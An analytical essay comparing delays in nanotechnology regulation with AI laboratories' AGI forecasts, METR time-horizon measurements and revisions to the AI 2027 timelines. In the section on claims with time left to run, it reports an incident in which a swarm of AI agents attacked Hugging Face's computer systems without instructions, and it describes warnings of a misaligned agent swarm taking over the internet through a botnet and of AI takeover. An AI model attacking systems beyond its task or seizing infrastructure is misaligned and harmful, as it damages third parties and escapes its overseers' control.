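The American law also made it hard to obtain safety data on existing chemicals, as the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, explains in *Out of Hibernation*. The EPA could require companies to hand over existing health studies, but to order new tests it first had to find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which was difficult to show without tests. The act offered another route to testing for chemicals that companies produced in substantial quantities, but that was little help with materials made in small batches.

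Expensive testing, commercial secrecy and limited research funding made matters worse. A senior EPA research official told the inspectors that a traditional toxicology study cost about $10 million and took five years. Small changes in a particle's size, shape or coating can alter its toxicity, so a study of one version may be of little use in judging another. An EPA official estimated that up to 90 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained claims of commercial secrecy, which kept outside scientists from checking the data. In 2010 the US government spent $91.6 million on research into nanotechnology's health, safety and environmental risks, according to figures cited by Bosso. This was three times as much as in 2005, but only about 5 per cent of its $1.7 billion nanotechnology research budget.

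Officials in Europe also began with the laws they had. The European Commission decided that REACH already covered nanomaterials and that it would consider later whether they needed specific requirements. But REACH requires registration only when a company makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year, while the French register's threshold is 100 grams. FoodNavigator's *Voluntary nanotechnology reporting launched in UK* (2006) reported that Britain's food regulator had reviewed its laws and found gaps in areas including particle size, packaging and nanoscale versions of ingredients it had already approved.

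Bosso attributes this reliance on old law to path dependence, meaning that past choices limit what officials can easily do now. Congress wrote most of the important American environmental laws between 1969 and 1976, and later court rulings and political stalemate made them hard to change. He concluded in 2016 that fundamental reform was unlikely without a crisis. Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act that June without a crisis over nanotechnology, but this came 40 years after it passed the original act. The amendment gave the EPA power to order tests without first finding a risk.

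Old law explains why the EPA had so few test results, but not why the reporting rule took so long. The agency issued that rule under a power it had held since 1976, but for most of those years it lacked an agreed definition and the White House's approval.

### How food packaging got stuck

In at least one industry, food packaging, companies held back rather than press for clear rules, even though uncertainty is bad for investment. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) examines this deadlock, called a waiting game, in which each party holds back until another commits first.

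Nanotechnology's promise was large but general. Food packaging made up over a third of the roughly €400 billion market for packaging materials, and industry observers expected nanotechnology to change a quarter of it within a decade. Researchers were working on plastics with tiny clay particles that keep air out, silver particles that kill microbes, and sensors that detect spoiled food. The food company Kraft had started a nanotechnology research consortium in 2000.

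The companies also remembered the European public's rejection of genetically modified food and feared the same reaction. Large supermarket chains could effectively decide whether a new package reached the market, and packaging companies had no assurance that the chains would accept one. Food brands, retailers, distributors and waste managers all wanted different things, so no single customer could tell a packaging company what to make. Before spending heavily, companies waited for regulators to explain which rules would apply, while regulators waited for companies to bring forward specific products to assess. Kraft reduced its visible involvement, and the consortium changed its name and found another sponsor.

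Te Kulve and Rip wrote three scenarios for how this might end. In one, nobody acts, researchers turn to work with quicker results and the promise fades. In another, regulators act first. Their rules reassure shoppers and retailers, which makes investment easier, but large companies gain an advantage because small ones struggle with the cost of compliance. In the third, researchers and companies persuade critical campaign groups to help plan new products, which makes them easier to accept. The scenarios were preparation for a workshop with people from the industry and do not test what would have happened.

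The study relies on documents and interviews, so it shows more clearly that a deadlock existed than how much it mattered. Packaging companies had other reasons to hesitate, such as the cost of the materials and a growing preference for research on sustainability. Still, the absence of rules was one of the things that slowed the technology, which goes against the common assumption that rules only slow a technology down. For people who wanted a moratorium, though, a deadlock was not a bad outcome.

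A similar problem probably weakened the EPA's programme. A company that submitted worrying data might attract regulation, bad publicity or lawsuits, while a competitor that stayed silent risked very little. The EPA said it would consider the early submissions when deciding whether to compel reporting, but this threat applied to the whole industry, and no company could remove it just by submitting its own data.

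### Revolutionary for investors, ordinary for regulators

Promoters called nanotechnology radically new when they spoke to investors and ordinary when safety came up, and this habit also affected how widely they used the word. *Expansions of Nanotechnology* reports Arie Rip's 2006 observation that they attached "nano" to a very wide range of research when they wanted to support a promise.

In the United States, the National Nanotechnology Initiative's focus on special nanoscale properties justified a separate research budget, while the EPA treated a nanoscale version of an existing chemical as the same chemical. Yet the EPA wrote that the properties that make these materials useful may also make some of them dangerous.

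Promoters also held risks to a higher standard of proof than benefits, even though many of the largest benefits were theoretical. In 2010, the head of the office that coordinates the initiative responded to a news series on the dangers of nanoparticles by saying that officials should balance an "essentially theoretical risk" against the benefits of new products, economic growth and jobs.

The two descriptions can both be true. A silver particle can kill bacteria in a way that is new for a food container and still raise ordinary questions for a toxicologist about how much reaches the body, where it goes and what it does there. But promoters were inconsistent when they used the technology's novelty to win support and then denied that novelty was a reason for additional tests.

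Regulators might not have acted sooner even if everyone had called nanotechnology revolutionary. Bosso argues that the emphasis on uniqueness led to a dead end. If the materials were unlike anything before them, officials seemed able only to wait and see what happened or to ban everything until scientists were certain. Most researchers eventually stopped focusing on uniqueness and looked for similarities to familiar materials. Experience with asbestos and silica dust had already shown that people should not breathe in certain small, durable particles, and employers knew ways to prevent it. This was enough to justify basic precautions before anyone settled how new the materials were.

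### Did grey goo distract regulators?

Drexler's arithmetic shows why the idea of grey goo was frightening. If an assembler copied itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth if nothing stopped them. The calculation is correct, but it assumes a working assembler and an unlimited supply of energy and raw materials.

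This scenario may have taken up attention that regulators should have given to real particles, or it may have drawn attention that the particles would never have attracted by themselves. Rip and van Amerom's chapter "Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology", in *Governing Future Technologies* (Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues, 2010), traces the debate closely enough to compare the two possibilities.

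In January 2002 the reinsurer Munich Re raised general concerns about nanotechnology and got very little response. That July the ETC Group proposed a halt to making nanomaterials until scientists knew more about their environmental effects, and in January 2003 it called for a moratorium on commercial production. Its proposal concerned materials companies were already making, though it also listed grey goo among its worries. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny machines that escape human control, had appeared in November 2002. In April 2003 a British newspaper reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The Nobel prizewinning chemist Harry Kroto accused him of "a complete disconnection from reality", and the science minister denied that the scenario was feasible.

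Two months later the British government commissioned the academies' study. Rip and van Amerom regard the news about the prince as a contributing cause. The academies dismissed grey goo as not worth researching and advised caution about nanoparticles. The fear of grey goo was poorly founded, but it helped to produce the most influential early report on the real risks of nanoparticles.

Fear of a public panic also did some harm, because it led promoters to treat careful criticism as an attack. In July 2003 Greenpeace UK published a report that discussed nanotechnology's benefits and did not call for a moratorium. The head of an American industry group called it "industrial terrorism". The panic never really came. When the ETC Group searched the internet in 2004, it found that most references to the threat of grey goo came from promoters and scientists who feared that the public would believe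 in it.

In 2004, campaigners and promoters came to agree that nanoparticles were the most urgent risk to study. New toxicology results attracted wide coverage, and in May Swiss Re published a report that compared the risks of nanotubes with those of asbestos. Promoters could not easily dismiss Swiss Re as a campaigner, because an insurer has a financial interest in judging risks correctly. By the end of July, the academies had reported, Prince Charles had denied ever believing in grey goo, and the ETC Group had denied spreading the idea. In 2005, the chairman of the US House science committee, who had associated the Greenpeace report with people "on the extreme", said it was time to act.

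Fear of grey goo distracted people for perhaps two years, and even then it drew some attention to nanoparticles. Officials and campaigners had dropped it by 2004, so it can't explain a delay that lasted until 2013 in Europe and 2017 in the United States.

The fear of a backlash lasted longer and had a subtler effect. *Frames and comparators*, a study of public debates about new technologies, reports that politicians and scientists worried nanotechnology would meet the same suspicion as biotechnology. They responded by promising to develop it "responsibly", emphasising economic progress, leaving the risks mostly to scientists and calling for more research. More research was necessary, but it also let officials act without committing to a rule.

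### What did the delay cost?

The strongest defence of the slow pace is that nanomaterials were regulated all along. The EPA reviewed more than 50 notices for new nanoscale chemicals from January 2005 through 2008, and more than 120 by 2011. It restricted how companies could use some of these materials, made them supply gloves and respirators, limited releases into the environment, and ordered tests in some cases. These decisions were binding on the companies involved years before the reporting rule. American food, drug and pesticide laws also applied to nanomaterials in those products.

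Coverage was still far from complete. Of the 52 chemicals in the early submissions to the voluntary programme, EPA staff thought 18 might count as new. The other 34 were existing chemicals at a smaller size, so they did not go through the reviews for new chemicals. The EPA said in its interim report that it had found no submission that warranted action to prevent an unreasonable risk, but this is weak reassurance because so few submissions contained toxicity data.

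Known harm to people has been limited. In spring 2006, users of a German bathroom spray called Magic Nano reported health problems, and this briefly seemed to be nanotechnology's first public accident. The cause turned out to be the aerosol, and the product may not have contained any nanomaterial. A more serious case was reported in 2009, when doctors in Beijing described seven women with severe lung damage after months of spraying a coating in a badly ventilated workshop. Two of the women died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but other specialists doubted that the particles had caused the damage, because the women had also breathed in chemical fumes.

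Laboratory evidence gives more reason for concern. Some long, stiff carbon nanotubes cause the same kind of inflammation in mice as asbestos fibres. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal studies. In 2022 the European Union banned titanium dioxide, a white pigment that contains some nanoparticles, from food. Its food safety authority could no longer rule out that the pigment damages DNA, though it had not shown that eating the pigment had made anyone ill. Companies had added it to food for decades before anyone spoke of nanotechnology, so the ban also suggests that an old approval is not enough to assume a substance is safe.

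On this evidence, the wait did no large visible harm to the public. One reason may be that many early products happened to hold their nanoparticles inside a solid, such as a tennis racket or a car part. The EPA's inspectors thought in 2011 that public exposure had probably been limited. Workers who handled loose powders faced a greater risk.

It is too early to know whether those workers were harmed. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so a similar disease in someone who handled nanotubes in 2005 might not show until the 2030s or later. To link the disease to nanotubes, doctors would need to know who worked with which material and how much they breathed in. The voluntary schemes collected very little of that information, and later reporting rules cannot fill in the missing records.

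## What dates have AI laboratories given, and how have they fared?

No one could check the $1 trillion forecast for nanotechnology until about 15 years after it was made. AI laboratories often give dates only months away, so several of those dates have already passed. The table lists eleven of the laboratories' timelines.

| Speaker | When | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
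| Elon Musk, xAI | May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by "2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
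| Sam Altman | 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" during President Trump's term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | June to September 2025 | Failed; a narrower version came late |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Came true, by OpenAI's own measurements |
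| Elon Musk | Early 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | If scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer", "we are likely to get" a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | June 2027 to June 2028 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | AGI is "probably only a few short years away" | No date | Too vague to judge |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
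| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | A worry that "in 6–12 months" a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

Only three of these claims can be scored so far, too few to calculate a success rate for anyone. The five experts in the 1995 nanotechnology poll were at least all asked the same questions, whereas laboratory leaders decide for themselves what to predict.

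### The claims that have come due

Musk's claim is the clearest failure. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a scorecard on AI predictions, records his answer of May 2024. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* reports that late that year he still expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No system met that description by then. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that he postpones the date by twelve months every January. A government cannot use a forecast that is always about a year away to decide when to be ready.

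In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by about September 2025. He missed by a wide margin if he meant code in general. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* cites later public estimates of around 25 to 30 per cent at major companies. According to Intelligibberish, the claim became one about Anthropic alone when the deadline passed. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing "most of the code at major AI companies". "Most" could be well short of 90 per cent, and AI companies are a small part of the software industry. Still, he was right that programming would change quickly.

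Altman's claim about agents can't turn out wrong, because he said only that we "may" see them. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) lists it among the bold predictions, but anyone scoring it must decide what counts as a material change. AI was assisting with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Altman's supporters could reasonably call that material, though his critics could reply that most companies had hardly changed.

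OpenAI's research intern goal is the most useful case because the company named a month and later explained what it had built. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

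In November OpenAI released more detailed figures, which Udinmwen (2026) summarised in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model. From the September announcement, most people would picture an intern who could finish more of the research tasks alone. The figures are still compatible with OpenAI having met its date, because the definition, which OpenAI wrote and judged itself against, allows for human direction and sets no success rate.

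### The claims with time left to run

Amodei's June 2026 statement is conditional on the scaling laws, the observed pattern in which AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power. If progress slowed, he could say that the condition had failed without conceding that the forecast was wrong.

His dates have moved less than Musk's. In January 2025, his latest date for AI better than almost all humans at almost everything was the end of 2027. In June 2026, his latest date for a "country of geniuses" was mid-2028. If the two are roughly the same thing, his latest date slipped by about six months over those 17 months, while his earliest slipped by the full 17, from January 2026 to June 2027.

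TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes Hassabis's forecast of AGI in "a few short years" and his definition of it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". That demanding definition would rule out a system that writes excellent software but cannot learn a new job as a person does. But the forecast has no end date, so nobody can say when it would be wrong.

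The swarm claim is a conditional warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) first describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without instructions to do so, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that a swarm with greater abilities and a similar level of misalignment "could be capable" of taking over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If September 2027 passes without such an attack, he may still have been right about the capability, because companies may have made their agents safer in the meantime. To score him fairly, evaluators would have to test what a swarm could do.

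### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has a measure of AI ability that does not depend on laboratories' claims. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may work for a much shorter time.

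In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of METR's tasks and few of them were very long.

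METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend held, the length would grow tenfold in a year, to about ten working weeks by November 2027.

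Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for forecasts of AGI because a competent employee spends much of the day deciding what is worth doing and whether it has gone well.

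The gap is even larger for ordinary work inside the laboratories. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with popular extrapolations of METR's chart. By those extrapolations, the best model on 1 September should have succeeded 80 per cent of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out at about 9 minutes.

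Part of this gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models the two companies were using. When Naam matches each model with its own extrapolation, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also discusses other objections, such as that some tasks in the internal data may have been impossible for anyone. The extrapolations he tests come from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's direct measurements. But a large difference remains even at the easier 50 per cent standard. OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of tasks of two to four hours, while METR's tests suggest a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of about a week.

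METR's horizon is therefore best read as a measure of what AI can do with a well-specified task and a clear way to check the answer. It is good evidence that these abilities are growing fast, but only weak evidence that a company could hand a week of somebody's job to AI.

### Outside forecasters were mostly too slow

Laboratory leaders tended to give dates that were too early, while outside forecasters usually gave dates that were too late, at least for AI's performance on tests. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, about 28 years ahead of that date.

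Todd also took part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) for numerical forecasts. Most expected the best model to reach a horizon of three hours at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and METR recorded this in April. Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the score had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

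*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast that AI would assist in 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. It also reports a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An early solution is consistent with that forecast, since the experts thought the event more likely than not, but few of them can have expected one within a year. According to the paper, nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about.

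The panel's experts also disagreed a great deal. Their disagreement accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Reporting only the median hides this disagreement, as reporting only the mean did in the nanotechnology poll.

Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. His rule fits Amodei's claim about code if one accepts the narrower version. He based the rule on 18 months of unusually fast progress and on outcomes that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue. Stretching Amodei's "year or two" by the same factor of up to three would give a range from mid-2027 to mid-2032, in which a government could fit more than one round of legislation.

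On the economy, the cautious forecasters have done better. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The same forecaster can be wrong about the economy and right about technical progress. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen. That July he also predicted the advances in mathematics, which did happen, although the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

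Some expert opinion cannot be checked yet. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. AI has beaten most forecasts since then, but these researchers may still prove right. Solving hard problems in mathematics is different from matching the full range of human abilities.

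### The AI 2027 authors moved in both directions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research and improving itself very quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explains that Kokotajlo's median date for this "intelligence explosion" had already moved to 2028, that 2027 was his single most likely year, and that the others on the team expected it later. Many readers took the title as the team's best guess.

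| Published | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median moves from 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | The group's new model gives dates 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | Slightly earlier |
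| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers | All the authors now expect it in 2027; in August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of it before 2029 |

The dates refer to different milestones, so they do not form a single series. The authors count coding as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The November milestone applies the same test to research, and is met when the company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

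In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project attributes its December 2025 revision largely to lower confidence that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it automated coding completely. The dates came forward again in spring 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite longer METR horizons and a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding fully, from three years of human work to one. The three judged that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario.

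By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become uneasy about relying on METR's chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, company revenue and how much faster AI makes software engineers work, and their dates hardly changed.

The large change in November came from a METR study of Anthropic. For 11 weeks, a small METR team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to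 1.4 with models from other laboratories included.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the study to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecast for AI systems that work as researchers assumes no deliberate slowdown, and their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of these systems between July 2027 and mid-2028.

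Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. They mostly attributed the mismatch to errors in the model rather than in the evidence. They may be right, but the METR estimate is uncertain enough that better data could remove some of the surprise. Revised estimates of the speed-up of research before full automation had also pushed their dates back in December 2025, so the biggest revisions in both directions depended on one number that outsiders could not measure.

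Other people shortened their dates too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. They were reacting largely to the same METR study, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than independent ones would be. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

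Reporting lags behind such revisions. In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034, but that revision dated from January. Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier in April, and slightly earlier again in August. Four weeks after Voss's article, Kokotajlo and his colleagues were writing about 2027.

### What pulls the dates forward and back

Laboratories have a financial reason to promise early dates. Intelligibberish calls the predictions marketing, because they attract headlines and investment and the speaker faces no penalty when they fail. Marcus likewise describes claims of imminent AGI as marketing by people who do not know the original definitions or are "deliberately lowering the bar". The two clearest misses, Musk's and Amodei's, were both too early, which is consistent with marketing but also with sincere enthusiasm.

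There is some evidence that the laboratories' forecasts are sincere. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that several company researchers they respect expect automated AI research sooner than they do, and say the same in private, where there are no investors to impress. Kokotajlo and colleagues give these views modest weight, arguing that if nobody inside the companies thought full coding automation was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

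When a laboratory's staff agree with its chief executive about an early date, their agreement may only reflect whom the laboratory hires. People who already believe in early dates are more likely to apply. Announcing an early date may also help a laboratory hire, since ambitious researchers want to be present when something important happens. There is little direct public evidence on how strong this effect is.

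Laboratory leaders also see models and internal results that outsiders do not, which is the best reason to take their dates seriously. This access should help most with claims about the next few months, but Amodei's claim about code was one of these, and it failed. He may have seen what was happening at Anthropic and expected other companies to follow sooner than they did.

Other pressures favour later dates or milder words, since a leader who expects ridicule for saying two years may prefer to say "a few". Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (trying to shape rules for its own benefit). In his June essay, which accompanied proposals for legislation, he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" about jobs. He also recalled how hard it had been to persuade policymakers when AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product.

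A laboratory may also understate what it already has. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. In its filing to list its shares, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A company has reason to emphasize rapid progress in such a filing because it appeals to investors, but also reason to be accurate because it can face lawsuits for misleading them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the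 models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

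METR learned of the difference because Anthropic gave METR's staff access to the private report. Outsiders still cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

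## Is AI enough like nanotechnology for the comparison to hold?

Nobody ever built an assembler, but that is a reason to discount the promise of AGI by the same amount only if AI shares the features that made the assembler fail. Officials and other outsiders may be tempted to rely on the comparison when they cannot check a laboratory's reasoning. Most published comparisons of the two technologies address other questions.

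American legislators connected nanotechnology with AI as early as 2003. That year's nanotechnology act listed AI that exceeds human capacity among the ethical and social concerns for researchers to study, as Klaessig notes in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*. The idea had come up at NSF-funded workshops on combining nanotechnology with biology, computing and the study of the mind.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

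Klaessig projected that AI would resemble nanotechnology on four of seven points: its definitions shift, people make similar kinds of promises about it, it creates new markets, and people judge it by its products. He expected it to differ in where its inventions come from, whether people also judge it as a process, and how ready regulators are for it.

Regulators' readiness matters most for timing, and Klaessig's evidence on it comes from two American agencies that faced the same promise. The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical, so its staff fill gaps in the safety data by looking at similar chemicals already on sale. If promoters are right that a material is fundamentally new, there may be no similar chemical to look at. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had less trouble because it already makes companies prove what they promise about every new drug,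 in stages, through clinical trials. Between 1970 and 2015 it received 359 applications for drugs that contained nanomaterials and handled them the same way.

Klaessig could not say who would fill the FDA's role for AI, because companies can put AI into almost anything. In his main example, the driverless car, he asked whether the owner, the manufacturer, the software company or the garage would be liable for a crash. He published in 2021, before a single chatbot could write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and a product-by-product comparison fits such a system poorly.

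Maynard and Dudley (2023), writing in The Conversation, credit much of nanotechnology's success to the many outsiders who helped plan it, including educators and activists. They complain that American officials consult mainly company chiefs and technical experts about AI. Maynard had co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he was partly assessing his own work. Outsiders were consulted, but it is hard to show that this caused the success. It also did little to speed up regulation. The EPA held many meetings and still had no binding reporting rule until 2017. Wide consultation is reasonable advice for a government that wants to keep public trust, but weak advice when time is short.

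Audétat (2022) argues in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that alarming stories about AI spread so well because promoters compete for limited public attention. By about 2010 nanotechnology's promises had become too optimistic to believe, and investors were glad to turn to alarming stories about AI and disruption. His main example is a 2013 Oxford University study that estimated 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation. The figure was widely repeated, while a more balanced 2014 survey of experts got almost no attention. In 2018 an OECD report put the share at 9 per cent.

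This explains why a frightening claim spreads widely, but such a claim can still be true. Audétat went further and treated general AI as a story disconnected from computer science. That view has held up poorly since the journal accepted his article on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The 2026 essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* argues that nanotechnology survived the failure of its popular story because the story was about tiny machines, while the useful work was chemistry. Companies could drop the word "nano" and keep selling the products, such as quantum-dot screens. Universities dropped it too, and the department where the essayist studied nanotechnology now teaches metallurgy and materials engineering. The essayist doubts that AI could survive in the same way, because its name implies a thinking machine and ChatGPT is both the showpiece and the product.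 If the public stopped believing in AGI, the essayist expects that the value of AI investments would fall violently.

The essay's own example of chess counts against part of this argument. Chess programs now beat every human player, and they work as well as ever even though hardly anyone thinks of them as intelligent. AI has therefore lost its association with intelligence before, one application at a time. The essay is more convincing about money, since investors who paid for AGI would lose a great deal if they got only a useful office tool.

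### Where the two are alike

| Point of comparison | Nanotechnology | AI | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Covers powders, medicines and chips | Covers chatbots, robots and chips | Yes |
| Near and far versions | Nanomaterials and assemblers | Competent desk workers and systems that outperform everyone | Partly |
| Who supplies the forecasts | Funding officials and market researchers | Mainly the laboratories | Yes |
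| State of the far version | Nobody has built an assembler | Systems already do part of what laboratories promised | No |
| Measuring progress | No agreed test of how close an assembler was | Many tests, though most are tidier than real work | No |
| Main source of early money | Governments | Private investors | No |
| What promoters say about danger | Mostly played it down | Some warn of catastrophe | No |

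A loosely defined name has done similar damage in both fields. Tim Harper founded Cientifica, the consultancy behind one of the trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecasts. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, he recalls that the firm's 2003 report called the category close to meaningless because it lumped together cosmetics, solar cells and drug delivery. "A scale of measurement is not a market segment," he writes. Cientifica published a huge total anyway, and Harper admits that such forecasts opened doors. He finds the same lumping together in forecasts of the AI market, which can add data-centre chips to call-centre software and military systems.

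Critics also lost time by worrying about nanotechnology as a whole. The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who regretted worrying about the "ology" instead of working out which parts of it were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. People who argue about whether "AI" is dangerous risk losing time in the same way, because a tool that sorts job applications and an agent that can break into computers need very different rules.

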